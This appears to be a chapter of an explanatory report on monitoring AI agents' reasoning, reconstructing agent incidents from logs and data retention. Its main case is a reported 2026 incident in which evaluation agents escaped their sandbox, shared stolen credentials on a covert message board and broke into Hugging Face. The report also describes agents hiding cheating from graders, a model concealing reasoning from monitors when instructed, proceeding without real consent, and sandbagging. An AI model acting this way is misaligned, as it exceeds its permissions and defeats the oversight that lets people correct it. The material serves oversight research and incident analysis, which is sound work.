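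In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader set of tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes and applies. One model performs a task, a second model acts as monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare its answer with a known result. The questions come in three kinds:

- After a controlled change, such as an added hint, did the change influence the answer?
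- On a problem with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, which steps did the model take?
- Does the output have a particular property, such as code that games its own test?

The score, called g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

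Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally improves as models write longer reasoning. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did substantially better than those that had only the actions and final output. Longer reasoning doesn't help every model equally. In tests by Gema and colleagues, raising the reasoning setting reduced silent adoption on both sizes of gpt-oss but did not do so consistently on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling.

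The benefit also depends on the monitor and on where the information came from. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to a user's preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning added 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when the cue was in a tool result. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. These gains are much smaller than those in OpenAI's tests, which is plausible because the tailoring is often visible in the answer itself when it concerns someone's politics.

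### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, says that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, a monitor that reads only the reasoning does worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and so does one that reads both the reasoning and the actions. A monitor that reads only the actions does better on Astra.

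Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning. Astra often omits the evidence a monitor needs, and it writes nothing or almost nothing more often than Sol. In several tests, the difference largely disappears when both models write at length. In two tests it remains, because the change in the prompt shifts Astra's answers while its reasoning gives a justification that appears independent of that change. Astra's wording also contributes to the decline. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol described it more plainly as bypassing a constraint.

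OpenAI found that Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, said that a model might write out its reasoning because it needs to or merely because it tends to, and noted that existing tests didn't distinguish the two. OpenAI reports that both the need and the tendency seem weaker in Astra.

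Another test measures how well a model can control its written reasoning by giving it a question and an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, the question asked which official had a certain nickname, and the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Nothing it wrote led to the name, so the example clearly shows the direct route from prompt to answer.

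A model with that much control could in principle write reasoning that misleads a monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, including against parts of OpenAI's own monitoring system. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the working for a difficult task inside unrelated text. If it can't, the risk may be largely limited to harmful actions that need little reasoning. Monitors with access to both the actions and the reasoning caught far more than monitors with access to only the reasoning.

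OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This caveat applies to the evasion results but not to the drop in scores on the tests by Guan and colleagues, which appeared without any such instruction.

OpenAI also argues that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A model that is harder to monitor could get fewer flags for the same behaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the serious category covers actions such as deleting data without approval, which a monitor can usually find in the tool calls.

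A model's design may eventually matter more than its habits in determining how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about the effect on Astra itself than about other companies extending the method until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

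### What happens when training grades the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Suppose a developer wants to stop a refund agent from paying claims it has reason to doubt. During training, the agent writes, "This claim looks false, but a refund will close the ticket," and issues the refund. If the grader reads the reasoning and gives a low score, training makes both the reasoning and the refund less likely. The agent can then score better by refusing doubtful claims, or by issuing the same refund after writing, "The claim meets the policy." The grader can't tell whether that sentence is an honest assessment or just acceptable wording, so training may reinforce either.

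The second outcome is worse than the starting point, because the bad refunds continue and the log no longer shows that they are bad. Some developers therefore have graders score only the actions and the final answer, without seeing the chain of thought. The model is then not directly rewarded for reasoning that looks good. Staff can still read the reasoning, see that the agent is paying claims it doubts, and correct the task or the grader.

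OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on its reasoning. Yet Astra gained more control over its chain of thought during training than earlier models did. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, and has so far found that the increase correlates with the ability to act without written reasoning. Keeping reasoning away from the graders therefore removes one known incentive but may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

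Monitoring makes this separation harder to maintain. OpenAI's incident report on the Hugging Face breach describes monitors that read reasoning during training and alert staff, who can stop a run. If engineers also used those alerts to adjust rewards, the monitor would become a grader. Even without adjusting rewards this way, a company that keeps changing its training until the alerts stop could end up selecting for models that don't trigger them.

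### What the reasoning can reveal

Despite these weaknesses, the chain of thought sometimes contains information that appears nowhere else. A tool call to delete a log file looks the same whether the agent is freeing disk space or hiding a mistake. In the training and evaluation runs that OpenAI reviewed after the breach, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs so that an automated grader wouldn't notice cheating. OpenAI said the models were "highly explicit" about this in their reasoning.

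In a milder example from the same review, an agent that couldn't find a file for its task searched the Hugging Face website. The web request alone looks like ordinary research, but in its reasoning the agent connected the search to its guess that the test exercise had come from that site. OpenAI also used models' written reasoning to count how often they probed their surroundings during one training run, and found that the rate had risen.

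The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where attacks on outside systems were out of bounds. Astra often asked the user for permission, and in 27 percent of cases it went ahead although it had received only automated replies. A log of messages and actions alone would not show whether Astra had mistaken those replies for a person's consent, but in some cases its raw reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated.

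A model's reasoning can also show that it suspected it was being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Good behaviour in those runs is weaker evidence of how the model behaves with real users. The institute reports that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, but that it is unclear how much this affected its behaviour.

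Poor work is perhaps the hardest to judge from actions alone. If an agent overlooks duplicate refunds in an audit, its tool calls may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. OpenAI gives deliberate underperformance as a reason for keeping reasoning, though Astra, when told to, could also conceal such behaviour from monitors built to detect it.

These uses mostly depend on admissions. A statement in the reasoning that a claim is probably false is good evidence that the model had that information before it acted, since it had little to gain by inventing it. A statement that the claim is valid proves much less. *Mind the GAP* applies this asymmetry in an automatic check that flags runs in which the reasoning mentions a risk and the model makes a forbidden tool call anyway. The check works only on models that expose their reasoning, and it finds only the phrases its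 designers listed.

### OpenAI's claim about an earlier alert

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI claims in its incident report that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

The dates make this plausible. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and were posting requests for evaluation material on an improvised message board the same day. On 10 July, one of them shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials there, and the breach began on 11 July. The models also wrote explicitly about other kinds of cheating in their reasoning. Until then, OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, so it may have failed more because of what it covered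 than because of how it worked.

But the claim comes from OpenAI, the company whose monitoring failed, and OpenAI says it improved its detection of this type of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight. A fairer test would run the same monitor on incidents its developers hadn't studied. It would also count how often the monitor pages someone for harmless activity, since a system that raises hundreds of false alarms a day could also have caught the breach.

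The claim also doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributes, because OpenAI's "chain-of-thought monitoring" examines tool actions and sequences of activity as well. In preliminary experiments, a separate system that reviews tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested, so the actions alone might have been enough to raise an alarm.

An alert doesn't stop an agent either. On 27 June, a security tool reported agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, then resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff had followed such a rule in July, a day's warning would have been more than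 enough time.

Even if the claim is right, it is about the models in that incident. Astra writes shorter reasoning and has more control over it, so the monitor would have less evidence to use.

### Reading internal representations

The safety overview concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought. One possible way is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the next token. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that appears when a text contains a hidden instruction. A probe could in principle respond to the instruction in a delivery note even if it never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

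A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. A positive result shows that the model represented the instruction, but not that the model acted on it. To test whether it did, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the refund changes. They also need access to the model's internals. A shop that rents a hosted model can't log the activations because it doesn't receive them, so it would depend on the provider to run the probe during the call or to repeat the call later.

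OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring, along with training methods that encourage readable reasoning without rewarding concealment. It says there is real uncertainty about whether these efforts will keep its models monitorable as they become more capable.

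## How an agent's actions are reconstructed from its records

Suppose the shop's bank statement shows twelve refunds that no customer asked for. The agent may have issued them, or an employee, or a thief with the shop's token. The evidence is spread over several systems, and some of it may be missing. A review can proceed in seven steps:

1. Fix the scope. The reviewers write down the period, the systems and the questions, such as who issued each refund between 1 and 7 October.
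2. Collect the records. They copy the logs before anyone overwrites them, and note who chose what to hand over.
3. Align the times. They convert every log to one time zone and correct for clocks that disagree.
4. Join actions to agents. They use refund numbers, call identifiers and run identifiers to match each payment to a run.
5. Test completeness. They draw refunds at random from the payment log and look for the tool call behind each one.
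6. Infer the cause. They list the possible explanations and look for evidence that fits one and contradicts another.
7. State their confidence. They separate what a record shows directly from what they inferred, and name the gaps that could change the result.

Reviewers often have to go back a step. For example, if three of the twelve refunds match no tool call, reviewers need more records before they can say anything about the cause.

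### Three accounts of one intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how these steps work on a much larger case. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Agents got out of their sandbox through Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

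Three accounts followed, each with a different scope. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. OpenAI published its incident report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs on 26 August.

| Account | Period | Main records | Limits of its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
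| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Agent logs from an outside machine, and its own platform logs | Relies on OpenAI for events inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | May to July | Training and evaluation runs, security alerts, Artifactory | Leaves its handling of alignment incidents to a separate review |
| Wijk and colleagues (METR and Redwood) | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July | Agent transcripts and the agents' message board | Excludes safeguards, the extent of the compromise and OpenAI's own investigation |

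What a count includes depends on the scope of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the message board up to 13 July, but the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. OpenAI set the period, and it agreed on seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI added one of these questions, which was whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour.

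### How Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The later timeline groups about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The count depends heavily on logs from a machine outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a code-testing service that someone else ran on another company's platform, and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. Its staff matched the entries to shell commands and test submissions, then compared them with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

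The figure of 17,600 is therefore the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered. People outside the company cannot tell from it how many actions the agents took, because the company retrieved only some of the logs and deciphered only most of the agents' encrypted material.

Some of the counted actions happened before the agents got into Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology company's summary, gives the count for each day:

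| Day | Actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

OpenAI dates the start of the Hugging Face compromise to 11 July, so about 28 percent of the actions were preparation. Actions also vary in size, since one shell command can list a folder or start a program that runs for hours. The number of actions reflects fairly well how busy the agents were, but it is a poor guide to how much damage they did.

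A search can miss evidence that is in the log. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that Hugging Face found after decoding the agents' messages. If a reviewer searches for a stolen key and finds no match, they can't conclude that the agents never had it.

Evidence that something didn't happen has to come from a record that would have captured it. Hugging Face used network records to rule out a bulk copy of one internal database, because a large transfer would have appeared there. It also compared its published software packages with their expected fingerprints and found no changes. Not finding a command in the recovered agent logs would be much weaker evidence, because those logs were incomplete.

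### Putting the events in order

Hugging Face's timeline gives times to the minute in UTC. OpenAI's report often gives a date and a part of the day, such as "shortly before midnight on July 11". In July, midnight in San Francisco is 7 a.m. UTC, so a reader who assumed the wrong time zone could misplace an event by seven hours and get the order of events wrong.

The transcripts METR and Redwood received gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. OpenAI told them that reconstructing the missing timestamps wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available. Each transcript still preserves the order of one agent's actions, but the transcripts can't show whether agent A posted a password before or after agent B used it.

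An outside record can help narrow down when an action happened. If an undated transcript shows a look-up, a refund and a message in that order, and the payment log times the refund at 12:00:03, the look-up happened before then and the message after. The message board's entries also had timestamps. On their second visit, the investigators developed a way to estimate the times of single actions, which they describe as reasonably well validated. They warn that the times in their charts may be slightly off.

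### The alerts and the match on 20 July

OpenAI's incident report describes three alerts about agents in its research environment.

| Alert | What prompted it | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | An ExploitGym evaluation was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | Advised that the evaluation could continue |
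| 5 July | Trouble in Artifactory, which had stopped working late on 4 July | Someone had administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | Another ExploitGym run was behind them | Stopped the ExploitGym evaluations and investigated |

The people who responded to the first alert had already identified the message board, and an internal team had seen similar activity around 26 May. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed or understand what the communication meant. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents built a new board the next day.

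Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, there was still nothing to connect OpenAI's alert with Hugging Face.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in by comparing two sets of records. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been storing in an account at a third company, which the report calls Organization 1. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

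A matching credential suggests who an attacker was but doesn't prove it. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI therefore treats the match as showing only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its own investigation: the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account at Organization 1. An unrelated attacker might have picked up one of the same credentials, but is very unlikely to have left all three traces. Matches are the strongest evidence when few people could know the matching values, and several independent matches are much stronger evidence than one.

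### Recording, detection or disclosure

A notice may be late because the system failed to record the event, because staff failed to recognise it in the record, or because they recognised it and waited to tell anyone. Each cause has a different remedy, so a reviewer needs at least three dates: when the event happened, when someone responsible recognised it, and when the people affected heard about it.

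For OpenAI, the first date is 11 July, and the other two are both 20 July. The company took nine days to recognise its agents' part in the break-in, told Hugging Face the day it did so, and announced the incident publicly on 21 July. Its systems had recorded much of the activity, and monitoring tools had raised alarms before the break-in began. Most of the delay was therefore in detection, specifically in getting what one group of responders knew to the people who could stop the evaluations. Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. According to noze, several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them at the time.

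The gap was much longer at Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's welfare and Medicare payments, where access occurred on 18 June and notice came on 10 September, 84 days later. Those two dates don't show what caused the delay. If neither the agency nor the agent's operator had a log of the access until someone reconstructed one in September, recording failed. If a log existed from the start but nobody recognised the entry, detection failed. If somebody recognised it in June or July, most of the 84 days were a delay in disclosure. Only the date of recognition, supported by an alert, a ticket or an internal message, would distinguish a failure of detection from a delay in disclosure.

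### Joining actions to agents

Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent". METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The two descriptions come from different records. Hugging Face could read the commands that passed through one outside machine and the credentials they used, but many agents shared both, so its logs probably couldn't separate one agent from another. OpenAI's transcripts keep each run apart. (The shared Artifactory credential would have caused the same difficulty for anyone working only from that service's logs.)

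The message board linked the runs to each other. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from it, which OpenAI had copied on 20 July. There were far more entries than messages because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimate that a few thousand more remain among the entries they couldn't classify.

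The investigators selected these 1.2 million entries from a store of about 20 million because they began with "zz", the prefix agents used for their messages. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

The investigators could follow a request from one agent to the next by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE", part of an agent's name, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and realized their mistake only on their third visit.

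### Testing whether the records are complete

METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and colleagues had planned only the first, from 29 to 31 July, but returned on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August because of gaps in the data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

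Almost any agent will look like an intruder in transcripts chosen for signs of an intrusion, so those transcripts can't show what share of agents took part. The larger set also includes agents that used the board without attacking anyone.

To estimate how much was missing from their transcripts, the investigators randomly selected 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their set account for well over 95 percent of relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of that activity, because most have small gaps. Some gaps arose when an agent's working environment reset and wiped the latest part of the record.

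A sample of 100 can support estimates of this kind, but not precise ones. If a share m of all messages had no matching action, the chance that 100 random messages would all have one is

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰

For m = 3 percent, this probability is about 5 percent. So even if all 100 matched, the true mismatch rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If 92 of the 100 had matched, the true share of matches could plausibly be from about 85 to 96 percent.

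The test also cannot detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI selected the transcripts by their use of the board, and the investigators sampled messages from the same board, so such agents would be missing from both and would not lower the estimate. To check for them, reviewers could draw actions at random from Hugging Face's logs and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

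The investigators also looked for other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the agents' unapproved communication through Artifactory. Agents exchanged files through outside services too, though the transcripts suggest this was a small part of the total. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but they can't rule out that some did. Some of the transcripts contain altered tool results.

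### When a model reads the transcripts

Many of these transcripts are millions of tokens long. Reading 1,300 of them, at one million tokens each, would take one person more than 30 years full-time. In both investigations, language models therefore did most of the reading.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that running the model locally kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

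METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent directing many sub-agents. OpenAI supplied the access, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but a short excerpt was hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding text, so they often had to rely on Sol's account.

They report several errors that they didn't notice for some time, and expect that more remain. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was.

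Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5 percent of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but say they might have missed it. This concern applies most to summaries of motives and to the choice of which episodes to show a person, and least to findings that a simple program can check, such as the number of messages or the presence of a credential.

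Another team could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from a different developer and having people read a random sample. If the reviewers agreed, a shared bias towards Sol's own kind would be less likely, though two models can make the same mistake. The investigators could also insert known events into test transcripts and count how many the reviewing model reports. Without that count, a model's failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there.

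### LEDGER, a tool for reviewers

A summary is easier to check if every statement in it links back to a record. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that builds such links for a single agent session. The program runs beside the agent, copies the transcript unchanged and uses fixed rules to sort the contents into messages, tool calls, results and other records. A model then groups the records into units of work and phases, and connects them with labelled links.

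For the refund on order 1042, the links might be:

```text
order entry        --informs-->     refund call
refund call        --produces-->    confirmation R-5518
confirmation R-5518 --supports-->   "The refund has gone through"
```

A reviewer can follow the "supports" link from the agent's closing message back to the payment confirmation. If the message had no such link, the reviewer would know to look for the missing evidence. A "checked_by" link connects a result to the test that verified it.

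Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions in Codex. In one, an agent analysed air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because a software component was missing, and the display connects that failure to the repair, the successful second run and the final chart. In the other, an agent added a function to a programming library. The agent reported one passing test run in its closing message, but the record contained two. The first tested the main function, and the second tested a fix for missing data points. A reviewer could see which behaviour each run had tested.

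These examples show that the program can build usable paths from a claim to its evidence in an ordinary session. Kim and colleagues didn't test it on reviewers, so the examples don't show whether it helps them find more errors or find them faster. They also didn't measure how many links are correct or whether a second run would produce the same ones. They call the result an audit aid and keep the original records visible because the model that draws the links can be wrong.

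Both sessions were also short, and each involved one agent with no reason to mislead anybody. In the Hugging Face case, a reviewer would have to follow claims across hundreds of transcripts, some with altered tool results. If a claim relied on a false result, LEDGER would simply link the two. Its rule-based layer would still help, because it marks transcript rows that are missing or unrecognised.

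### Separating what happened from why

The records can establish many facts about an incident without revealing its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for identifying the cause. It divides possible causes into system factors (such as how developers trained the model), contextual factors (such as the task or an injected instruction) and cognitive factors (such as a misunderstanding of the request). To apply the framework, investigators need documentation of the system and information about its tools as well as activity logs.

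In the Hugging Face attack, the agents opened five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Hugging Face inferred that their motive was to steal the tests' solutions, and OpenAI's report likewise describes agents looking for answers online. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do.

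Wijk and colleagues studied the transcripts and the board and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task, so stolen answers would have been of little use to most of them. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same finding as a correction of its author's earlier view.

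An agent with either motive would open the same datasets, so Hugging Face's logs can't show which motive it had. The agents' written reasoning can help, although it may not reflect how they actually reached their decisions. The board messages are stronger evidence because agents used them to assign work to other agents, which then carried it out, and much of that work concerned the scorer and the transcripts. METR and Redwood's account of the main motive is therefore better supported, though some of the 700 agents may still have wanted answers.

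The wider causes fall under all three headings of the framework. Among the contextual factors, the evidence is strongest for impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 percent) have not been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of this difference may arise because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

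The system factors arose earlier, in training. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it reports that training sometimes rewarded the model for cheating. Probing increased during one training run, which is consistent with training having taught the behaviour, but a trend within one run doesn't prove it.

The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was a cognitive factor. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't built the check that the agents feared, and the flags the agents could already produce would have passed. A log of actions alone couldn't have revealed this, because the investigators needed the agents' reasoning to learn what they believed and information about the scorer to learn that the belief was false.

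An experiment can test a cause more directly than a log can. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions that its customers get, and found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure. This suggests that the bare test set-up contributed substantially to the incident. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, it doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

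### Who could check the findings

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. Readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals. This matters most for findings about intent, because a small change in wording can change the meaning.

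OpenAI also decided which records to hand over, and the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves. They took no payment apart from free model access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The test with 100 messages gives some protection against a selective handover of transcripts, but the board itself also came from OpenAI.

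Findings that appear in both companies' records, such as the dates of the break-in and the matching credentials, are easier to trust because OpenAI and Hugging Face kept their records separately and had different interests. The extent of the damage has had less outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded it, and noze noted in its summary of the timeline that no independent forensic analysis had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's report adds that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. These details don't contradict Hugging Face's statement that the agents reached only five customer datasets, since the repositories belonged to Hugging Face itself.

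## How long records are kept and what the law requires

Reviewers can match a refund in the payment log to a tool call in the harness's log only while both logs exist. Each company deletes its logs on its own schedule, and reviews often start late. In the Services Australia case, notice came 84 days after the access, so a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted 54 days before the notice.

### What two model providers keep

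OpenAI stores two kinds of data from its developer interface, abuse monitoring logs and application state. It uses the logs, which can contain prompts and responses, to look for misuse and normally deletes them within 30 days. Application state is the data a feature needs to work. If the harness uses OpenAI's Responses API, OpenAI stores each response for at least 30 days by default, but the harness can turn this off. OpenAI keeps data in its separate conversation and agent services until the customer deletes it.

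Anthropic's limit is similar. According to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes inputs and outputs from its developer interface within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, it may keep the content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that for most models the company doesn't retain conversation content by default. The 30 days are therefore a deadline for deletion, and a shop can't count on finding a copy before then.

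Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also offers companies a compliance service that collects transcripts of Claude Code sessions from employees' computers and stores them for six years by default.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider agrees not to store prompts or responses once it has returned the response. Anthropic and OpenAI offer ZDR only to customers they approve, and both make exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. ZDR also doesn't cover some features. For example, a ZDR customer can still use Anthropic's code execution tool, but Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days.

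ZDR doesn't bind other companies either. If the refund tool runs on a payment company's MCP server, that company may keep the order number and amount for years after the model provider has discarded them.

### What is left 60 days after the refund

The agent refunded order 1042 on 7 October 2026. If the shop's accountant first questions the refund on 6 December, 60 days later, the records the model provider still has will depend on the arrangement the shop chose.

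| Arrangement | What the provider probably still holds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API with default settings | Nothing the shop can count on, because the guaranteed 30 days have passed |
| OpenAI, stored conversations | The conversation, unless the shop deleted it |
| OpenAI with ZDR | No prompts or responses |
| Anthropic, standard terms | No prompts or responses, unless a classifier flagged them |
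| Anthropic with ZDR | Classifier results, and any flagged content |
| Claude Managed Agents | The session transcript, unless the shop deleted it |

Even if a copy survives, the shop may not be able to get it. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs to enforce its own policies, so it might not share them with customers.

The shop therefore depends on its own records. If the harness saved the transcript and the shop kept it, the accountant can read Ana's instruction, the look-up result and the rule that allowed the payment. If the shop also deleted its logs after 30 days, the payment service can still confirm that 40 dollars went out under R-5518, on a token that named Ana and refund-agent-07. But nobody could establish what Ana had asked for, or whether the order entry contained an injected instruction. The response identifier wouldn't help, because the provider no longer has the record it refers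 to.

### The dispute over zero retention

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped routinely offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models in the Fable and Mythos lines for which the company requires at least 30 days' retention, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retention is needed because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, and a filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect them.

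Many customers objected to having their data retained. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies in regulated industries found it difficult to use models that come with data retention. When another company holds their data, they have to revise contracts and notify their own customers. Some must also follow rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents.

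In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepted that some risks show up only across interactions, but proposed to look for them without keeping readable content. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, keeps the content on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks then send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as opposites, but Anthropic has since announced a similar design and is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention until that design is ready.

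Both designs make the operator more responsible for the audit trail. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts using information in their own systems, which they can do only if they have saved it. An operator that holds the storage and the keys can also delete the evidence, so an outside reviewer would still want a witness's checkpoint.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules don't apply to an agent that only refunds shop orders, because it is in neither group.

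In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. If a software firm builds a loan agent on a model from Anthropic and sells it to a bank, the firm is the provider of that system and the bank is the deployer.

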